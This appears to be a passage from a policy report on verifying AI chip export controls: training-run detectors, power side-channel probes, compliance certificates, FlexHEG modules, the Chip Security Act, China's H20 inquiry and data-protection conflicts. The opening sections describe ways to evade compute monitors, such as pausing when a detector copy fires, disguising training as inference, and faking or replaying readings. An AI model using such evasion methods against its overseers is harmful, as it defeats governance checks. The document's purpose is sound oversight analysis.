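The most successful evaders knew how the detector worked. One ran a copy of it and paused training whenever the copy estimated more than a 30 percent chance that training was under way. Such methods hid up to 94 percent of training from an earlier version of the detector. The final version caught 43 to 87 percent of training hidden by a method it had not encountered before. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the detector caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This result is encouraging for limits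 on frontier training, although no test used more than eight chips.

All these results depend on the readings being real. The owner controls the software that collects them and could make up numbers or replay readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want three additions to the hardware: a protected way to read the counters, a signature on the readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the detector.

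An inspector could avoid the owner's software by measuring the current in the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this on a single H200. From five-second recordings, they told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy on AI models the detector had not seen. They then tried four disguises:

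| Disguise | Training detected when the disguise was new |
|---|---|
| Splitting the weight update into small pieces | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 99–100% |
| Mixing light fine-tuning with decoy inference | 48–88% |

An extra rule based on the drop in power during a weight update raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. The light fine-tuning in that row adjusts only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so this disguise is of little use for training a frontier model from scratch.

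The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. Losses of that size would lengthen a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s from 293 days to between about 408 and 954. An owner might accept that delay, but it would give inspectors more time to find the run.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a similar probe as a continuous monitor. The probe detected all 188 periods in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 40,000 chips would produce about 109,000 false alarms a day.

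Testing the monitor with a known training job does not always reveal that the owner has corrupted the reference recordings. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss training that ran alongside inference, but it still flagged ordinary training.

Even an accurate detector would report inference on chips that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning, although that work is part of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge.

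### Reporting compliance without revealing the work

The least revealing report would be a yes or no on whether training stayed under a compute limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chip system certifying that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train, without disclosing the exact number. The chips would first have to add up their counts, because no single chip would come near a limit of 10^26 operations. One H100 at 40 percent of peak speed performs only about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.

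Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the government may choose the questions. It could ask whether training a model took more than 5 × 10^25 operations, then ask about a higher or lower number depending on the answer. Ten such questions would narrow the possible range to about a thousandth of its original width. A license using this method should fix the question and how often the government may ask it.

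A second design resembles Shavit's snapshot scheme. The operator keeps detailed logs, and the inspector gets only their hashes and picks a few to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for all data that enters or leaves a data center. A device on the network cables would hash the traffic, and the operator could watch the line to the inspector to make sure it carried only hashes. A secure facility would then re-run the selected work.

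The device would also have to stop the operator from hiding messages in permitted traffic, for example in the timing of data packets. It would even out the timing and overwrite the parts of packets that could be varied freely with random numbers that neither side controlled. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send a forbidden model out over the network, but it would not detect the training run inside the data center.

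The inspector sees very little under this design, but the operator has to keep its customers' questions and answers for as long as the agreement requires. Customers might reasonably worry more about that archive than about the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the packaging around each token in a typical chatbot service takes up about 200 bytes, so a service that produces a million tokens per second would store about 17 terabytes a day, uncompressed.

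The third option is to run the checking program inside an enclave. The government and the customer agree on a program that reads the training records, calculates the number of operations, and signs a certificate with the result. Attestation shows both sides that the enclave is running the agreed program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that auditors could begin by reading the records themselves and automate the check later. The program can examine only the records it receives, so an owner could withhold those of a forbidden run. Exposing the missing work would require a trustworthy meter.

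Enclaves hide a customer's work from the cloud company, which may be legally responsible for that work under its license. The checking program could solve this problem by giving the company a certificate to rely on. Enclaves also don't hide everything. Gu and colleagues found that someone controlling an H100 server could see when the system sent certain commands to the chip, and could estimate the size of some data transfers from how long they took.

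Finally, a customer could create a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone could check without seeing the data or trusting the chip. Checking a proof takes little computation, but creating one for training is extremely slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model.

Researchers have made faster progress with light fine-tuning. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), one machine took about 17 seconds to prove a step on 2,048 tokens in the less demanding of two settings, and checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. At that speed, the same machine would need more than 4,000 years to prove a frontier run on 17 trillion tokens, and each step would take much longer to prove because a frontier model is larger. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore useful for small jobs and for claims about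 finished models, but not yet for frontier training.

The table shows what each party would learn if the design worked as intended.

| Design | Government | Chip vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | Whether the owner kept the condition | Which chips someone checked, and when | The answer, and any readings its owner's rights include |
| Hashed logs | Hashes, and whether the selected records were accurate | Nothing | All the stored traffic, and which records the inspector chose |
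| Checker in an enclave | The result, and which program produced it | Which chips someone checked, and when | The result, and some timing and size information |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the statement that the customer proved | Nothing | Only that statement, if the customer creates the proof |

In two of the designs, the vendor learns about checks because verifiers ask its server whether a chip's certificate is still valid. A government or vendor could reduce this by keeping a local copy of the list of revoked certificates.

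### Chips in the owner's custody

Researchers have published physical attacks that broke some of the systems attestation depends on, The Hacker News has reported. Attestation can still be good evidence about a cloud customer, who normally doesn't touch the rented chips. But an export license usually binds the chips' owner, who can open the servers in private and keep attacking them for years. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false reports in that chip's name.

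Nvidia's security design is not meant to stop an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the inside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that enclaves may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat them would be hard to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access. A government would therefore also want seals, cameras or surprise visits at a foreign data center.

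### A secure module beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it could observe the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround the chip and the processor. If anyone tried to open it, the system would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

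The guarantee processor would check the chip's work locally and release only a signed result. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that reaches a limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests making the processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. It could then check samples of the main chip's calculations with roughly half a percent of that chip's computing power.

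In *flexHEG*, David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with the original concept, describes a system that protects the owner's secrets and does not allow covert surveillance. Petrie and colleagues would publish their whole design so that buyers and governments could look for hidden functions. Buyers would still need to confirm that the factory had built the published design, perhaps by scanning randomly selected modules.

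The module might also stop the chip if the owner failed to install an update every three months. The government would then keep some control over chips after export, which an ordinary license does not provide. An importing country could see this as a way for a foreign power to shut down its data centers. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the owner alone to several states jointly.

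Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, argue that such modules could let countries export AI chips widely while keeping detailed guarantees about how they are used. Many buyers would be better off with this arrangement than with a limit on the number of chips, but the technology is not ready. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described FlexHEG as still in an early design stage.

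Some parts exist. Researchers have a prototype that measures power in detail, and IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors whose enclosures have the highest US government rating. Engineers would have to adapt those enclosures to AI chips, which give off far more heat. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version for existing chips could be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing. The April 2026 assessment suggests it will take longer.

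### Location checks, the defense bill and Nvidia's software

A location check can find a smuggled chip, but it can't show what the chip is computing, so a chip verified to be in an approved data center in Johor may still be training a forbidden model. Usage meters don't show where a chip is, and one that records only inference may be on a chip smuggled to Shenzhen.

The main proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, focuses on where chips are located. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. The last method relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a signal from a trusted server to a chip and back takes 4 milliseconds round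 trip, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away.

A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of enactment the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have, as far as practicable, a mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. An owner who trained a forbidden model at the approved address would pass this check. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. The concern is fair, since an owner who knew the date could bring missing chips back for the count.

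The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Foster said the company had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Supporters want to add the bill to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the defense bill on 3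 December.

According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export bills, and the final text could appear within days. The most prominent bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since Newsroom America listed it in November among three chip bills under consideration. None of them had become law by 4 December.

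In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that data center operators could choose to install on their fleets. Nvidia's existing management tools can report how busy a chip's arithmetic units are and how much data it exchanges with other chips. Rahman and Tajdari say these measurements would improve their detector. An honest operator could use such records to support its account of what its customers did, but a dishonest one could leave the software off or give it false readings, unless a license required the software and the chip itself signed the readings.

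## Compliance data and the data laws of importing countries

The laws of importing countries may prevent an operator from proving its compliance, even if it wants to. The records that would satisfy BIS describe customers, employees and buildings in those countries, and the laws restrict what a company may give a foreign government.

### What operators have to keep or hand over

BIS set out its demands for data mainly in the January 2025 guidelines for data centers, the January 2026 terms for H200 chips, and the November 2026 rule on remote access. It never enforced the guidelines, but they list the most demands, and officials could copy any of them into a new license.

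| Data | Where BIS asked for it | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts for each site | 2025 guidelines | Trade secret; possibly a state secret at a government site |
| Usage logs | 2025 guidelines | Customers' trade secrets; personal data if an entry points to a person |
| Staff vetting records | 2025 guidelines | Personal data |
| Stakes and loans from arms-embargoed countries | 2025 guidelines | Trade secret; personal data if the investor is an individual |
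| Security plans and assessments | 2025 guidelines; H200 terms (physical security only) | Trade secret; possibly a state secret |
| Lists of customers | 2025 guidelines (current customers); H200 terms (remote users tied to eight countries) | Trade secret; personal data if a customer is an individual |
| Who owns each customer | November 2026 rule, as part of the operator's own checks | Often public; otherwise a trade secret or personal data |

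Under the guidelines, operators also had to keep their records for five years.

Personal data is information about an identifiable person. That usually includes login names, and it includes internet addresses if the operator can link them to users, but it doesn't include chip counts. The vetting records are the most sensitive personal data. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted operators to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or for any party on the Entity List or a US sanctions list. It also wanted extra vetting of the "continuing ties, relationships, obligations" of people who had worked for other companies based in those countries. A Malaysian technician who once worked for an unlisted Chinese software company might have had to explain which former colleagues she still knew, and the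 operator would have had to keep her answers.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Most usage logs qualify, since a rival could use them to infer when a customer's next model will be ready. State secrets depend on what a government chooses to classify. A cloud company might advertise the number of chips at its commercial site, while the army classifies the same figure for its own site.

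American cloud companies might have to collect even more data, because the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would make them verify their customers' identities and report large AI training runs. The proposed rule also contains requirements for foreign resellers.

### What four importers allow

The table shows whether an operator may send such data to BIS directly.

| Importer | Personal data | Confidential business data | Main provisions |
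|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Barred unless a treaty or an exception applies | Barred where it conflicts with EU or national law, unless a treaty or certain safeguards apply | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 48 and 49; Data Act, Article 32 |
| China | Needs government approval | Needs government approval | Data Security Law, Article 36; Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 |
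| India | Free unless the government restricts it | Free, subject to contracts | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, section 16; 2025 rules, rule 15 |
| United Arab Emirates | Allowed with safeguards or consent | Usually needs the customer's consent | Decree-Law 45 of 2021, Articles 22 and 23; penal code, Article 432 |

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement. The company can still send the data if it finds another ground in the regulation, such as the narrow exceptions in Article 49. One of these covers important reasons of public interest, but EU or member-state law must recognize the interest, so American national security is not enough. The GDPR also lets a company keep personal data to meet a legal obligation, but under Article 6(3) the obligation must come from EU or member-state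 law. An operator that kept the five-year archive of logs for BIS would therefore need a different justification.

Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends similar protection to other data that cloud companies hold in the EU. The companies must take technical, organizational and legal steps to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty covers a request, they may comply only if the foreign legal system requires such requests to be specific, proportionate and reasoned. Its courts must also be able to review the company's objections and weigh the legal interests of whoever supplied the data. A company that complies must hand over only the minimum. A request for one customer's records from a single month is much more likely to meet these conditions than a demand for all logs twice a year.

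China has the broadest ban on sharing data with foreign authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, so the ban applies whether a file is personal, secret or trivial. Fines reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can close the business. BIS has enforcement agents, so the ban would almost certainly apply to data they requested directly.

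Under the H200 terms, the Chinese buyer gives the list of remote users to the exporter, which passes it to BIS. The buyer could argue that it has only given data to a business partner, but a Chinese regulator could answer that the buyer knew the list would go to BIS. ByteDance and Tencent had received H200s by August 2026, so presumably their suppliers had filed the required lists and Beijing had either approved this or not intervened. The list also reveals much less than logs of the users' work would.

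India's data protection law allows personal data to be sent abroad, except to countries the government restricts. This part of the law takes effect in May 2027, under a timetable the government set in November 2025. Rule 15 will let the government set requirements for making personal data available to a foreign state or its agencies, so India could later require approval for such disclosures without passing a new law. Indian operators already collect much of the information BIS wants. Since 2022, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, has told data centers and cloud companies to record each customer's verified name and address, ownership, and reason for hiring the service, and to keep these records for at least five years.

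The UAE's data protection law permits transfers to countries with adequate protection, and to others if, for example, the parties sign a suitable contract or the person concerned expressly consents. It does not cover government data or companies in free zones that have their own data laws, such as Dubai's financial center. Under Article 28 of the center's law, companies should examine whether a public authority's request is valid and proportionate. Article 432 of the UAE penal code punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their work, unless the person concerned consents or the law allows it. These statutes are therefore less of an obstacle for a company like G42 than its work for government customers, whose records it could hardly share without the state's agreement.

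### China's inquiry into the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, about two weeks after the US government lifted its block on H20 sales (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had come to light. It ordered the company to explain the risks of "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip, and to submit proof (China Daily, 2025).

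China's regulator gave two reasons for asking Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20. The first was that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, which Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took as a reference to the Chip Security Act. The second was that unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was "mature". The statement quoted by TRT World (2025) cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

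Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had any backdoor giving someone remote access or control. A few days later it published a longer response, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that its chips "do not and should not have" such features. The post distinguished built-in controls from optional software that the owner can switch off, such as a phone's remote-wipe function. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware tracking or disabling, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

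Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 can secretly report its location or be shut down remotely. The regulator had better grounds for its concerns about where American policy was heading. A chip that satisfied the Chip Security Act would have some way of revealing that it had been moved. Researchers have also proposed modules that stop a chip when its owner fails to install an update, which a Chinese buyer could reasonably call a remote shutdown.

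Sales of the H20 never recovered. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the US block stopped shipments. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia asked some suppliers to pause production. Sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that large orders had not come through because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

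The inquiry was probably only part of the reason. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting. But a security inquiry gave officials a legal reason to discourage purchases without announcing a trade ban. They could use it again for any chip with a built-in meter, even one that reported very little.

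### A request for logs in Marseille

An operator can face conflicting demands from two governments even when they are on good terms. Suppose a cloud company in Marseille, with annual revenue of €1 billion, wants to rent 5,000 H100s to a Chinese carmaker's French subsidiary. That is about 79 million TPP, well above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule requires a license. BIS grants the license on the conditions that the customer not train any model with more than 10^25 operations and that the operator keep usage logs and produce them on request.

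A year later, BIS receives a tip that the carmaker has broken the limit. 5,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could reach that limit in 58 days. BIS writes to the operator asking for six months of logs within 30 days. The logs contain engineers' login names and IP addresses, when each job started and ended, and how many chips it used.

The operator needs a ground under the GDPR for transferring the names and addresses. The engineers could consent, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Article 49 also permits an occasional transfer of data about a limited number of people if the company has a compelling legitimate interest and notifies the data protection authority. That might cover one request about six engineers, but not a monthly feed.

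The operator could replace the names with code numbers, since BIS probably doesn't need the names to add up chip-hours. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that such data is not necessarily personal for a recipient that cannot identify anyone from it. However, BIS might be able to identify the engineers from other records.

The job records fall under the Data Act if French or EU law protects them, as trade secret law probably does. BIS's letter is specific, which helps the operator, but judicial review is harder to establish because Congress exempted BIS's export control functions from the usual statute on court review of agency decisions. A subpoena would help the operator more than a letter, because the government must ask a judge to enforce a subpoena if the recipient resists.

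France also has its own blocking law, from 1968. Its Article 1 bis forbids anyone from disclosing commercial or technical information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, except through treaties. The customer's consent is no defense. The operator has to notify a French government office, which gives its opinion within a month, but BIS's deadline passes before the month is up.

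| Choice | Possible penalty |
|---|---|
| Refuse BIS | Loss of the license and of future chips; a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction |
| Hand over all the logs | A GDPR fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, here €40 million; up to €90,000 for the company and six months in prison for an employee under the 1968 law |

At $30,000 a chip, twice the value of the transaction would be $300 million. The operator could point to BIS's own rule that officials working abroad should respect local law as far as possible, but that rule doesn't cancel the license condition. American courts have little sympathy for companies that use foreign law as an excuse. In a 1987 case about the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court ruled that the 1968 law did not stop American judges from ordering a company to produce evidence. French prosecutors have rarely enforced the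 law. In the best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000.

Many operators in this position would give BIS what it asked for and hope that nobody in France complained. That is a poor basis for a verification system, because an operator that breaks local law by cooperating has a reason to hide it, and a customer that finds out could sue.

### Ways to avoid the conflict

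The easiest remedy is a clause in the rental contract in which the customer agrees that the operator may give BIS specific records listed in the contract. This deals with most trade secrets and works well in India and for private customers in the UAE. It achieves little in China, where the state has to give the approval. It also doesn't resolve the problem of employees' personal data in Europe, although the operator can avoid much of that problem by designing logs that identify projects instead of people.

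A treaty can remove the bar altogether, because Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act both allow requests based on an international agreement. The January 2025 guidelines came close to this approach. Under them, the Bureau of Industry and Security would approve national validated end users from most countries outside the allied group only if their government had an arrangement with the US government. Such an arrangement could have specified who could see the logs. The European laws require an agreement in force, so a political statement would not have been enough.

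China has accepted such a deal once, under heavy pressure. For years it refused to let the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect the files of auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, American inspectors examined files in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had received full access for the first time. The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Washington has less leverage in the chip trade while Beijing is restricting imports of H200s.

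A third option is for the operator to show its logs to a local auditor, who reports whether the operator met the conditions. Britain, Germany and France did something similar for American supercomputers. BIS would have to trust the auditor's independence. BIS's 2025 guidelines let only firms recognized by FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, do the yearly security assessment. An Indian or Emirati firm might qualify, but BIS would be unlikely to accept a Chinese one. An auditor in China would also need permission to send its report to Washington.

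The operator could also keep every record in the country and export only a conclusion, such as a signed yes or no from the chips or from a checking program. A statement that a customer stayed below 10^25 operations contains no personal data and few trade secrets, so European law would rarely prevent its export. The Chinese definition of data covers any record of information, even one word, so an operator in Hangzhou would still need approval to send the statement to BIS. Officials could approve it far more easily than raw logs, because they could read the whole message. They would still object to a chip that sent it without the owner's permission.

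Even if only a yes-or-no conclusion leaves the country, someone has to inspect the underlying records when the answer is "no" or when BIS doubts a "yes". The license should therefore name the inspector and the place of inspection before the chips ship. For the Marseille operator, the inspector could have been a French auditor with a right to inspect the logs on site and a duty to report only the largest number of operations used for any one model. That report would have answered BIS's question without sending any engineer's name abroad.

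### Confidential computing for large customers

In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argued that the January 2025 rule made confidential computing "effectively illegal" because cloud companies would have to track what clusters of 10,000 or more chips were doing, to make sure that nobody was building frontier models on them for China. They expected companies that rent out bare machines, on which the customer installs all the software, to add monitoring programs.

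The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* did not ban confidential computing, and cloud providers could carry out some of its checks by asking the customer. A provider that saw signs of a foreign customer behind a large training job was told to "inquire if the customer intends to export the model", which it can do without reading the chips' memory. Patel and colleagues themselves noted that a provider should have a good idea of who is behind a job of that size.

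For many customers, aggregate reporting is enough, which is the usual reply to the critics. The operator reports how many chips each customer rented and for how long, and never looks at the work. Since 10,000 H100s need at least 117 days for 10^26 operations at 16 bits, a customer who rented them for 90 days cannot have completed such a run on them at that precision. At 8 bits the minimum is about 59 days, so only a shorter contract would rule out such a run. A customer with 100,000 chips could finish the run in about a month or spend the whole time answering users, and the reported totals would be the same. The January 2025 condition also covered training "in part", so even the smaller customer might have contributed to a larger run elsewhere.

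Aggregate reporting fits the November 2026 rule better because an operator can check its customers' ownership and capacity without seeing their workloads. Only the exception for recommender systems requires evidence of what the chips are being used for.

Nvidia's security design makes compliance data harder to collect. When the H100 runs in its confidential mode, it switches off its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. Detailed readings from those counters would therefore give a regulator some of the information that the mode is meant to hide. A regulator could still use a power meter outside the chip or an agreed checking program inside the protected area, but neither is ready to monitor a fleet of chips.

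A site's total can also reveal an individual customer's figures if the site has a single tenant, as a cluster built for one AI developer might. The operator could limit this by reporting less often or combining several sites, but BIS would then find it harder to link a suspicious quarter to a customer.

The EU's Data Act requires operators to take technical measures against unlawful foreign access, which pushes them toward confidential computing because they can't hand over data they can't read. If the Marseille company had used confidential computing, it could still have told BIS that the carmaker rented 5,000 chips for six months. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is enough for about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the limit in the company's license. BIS could not have told from this figure whether there was a breach, so it would have needed the carmaker's own training records, which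 the operator did not have.
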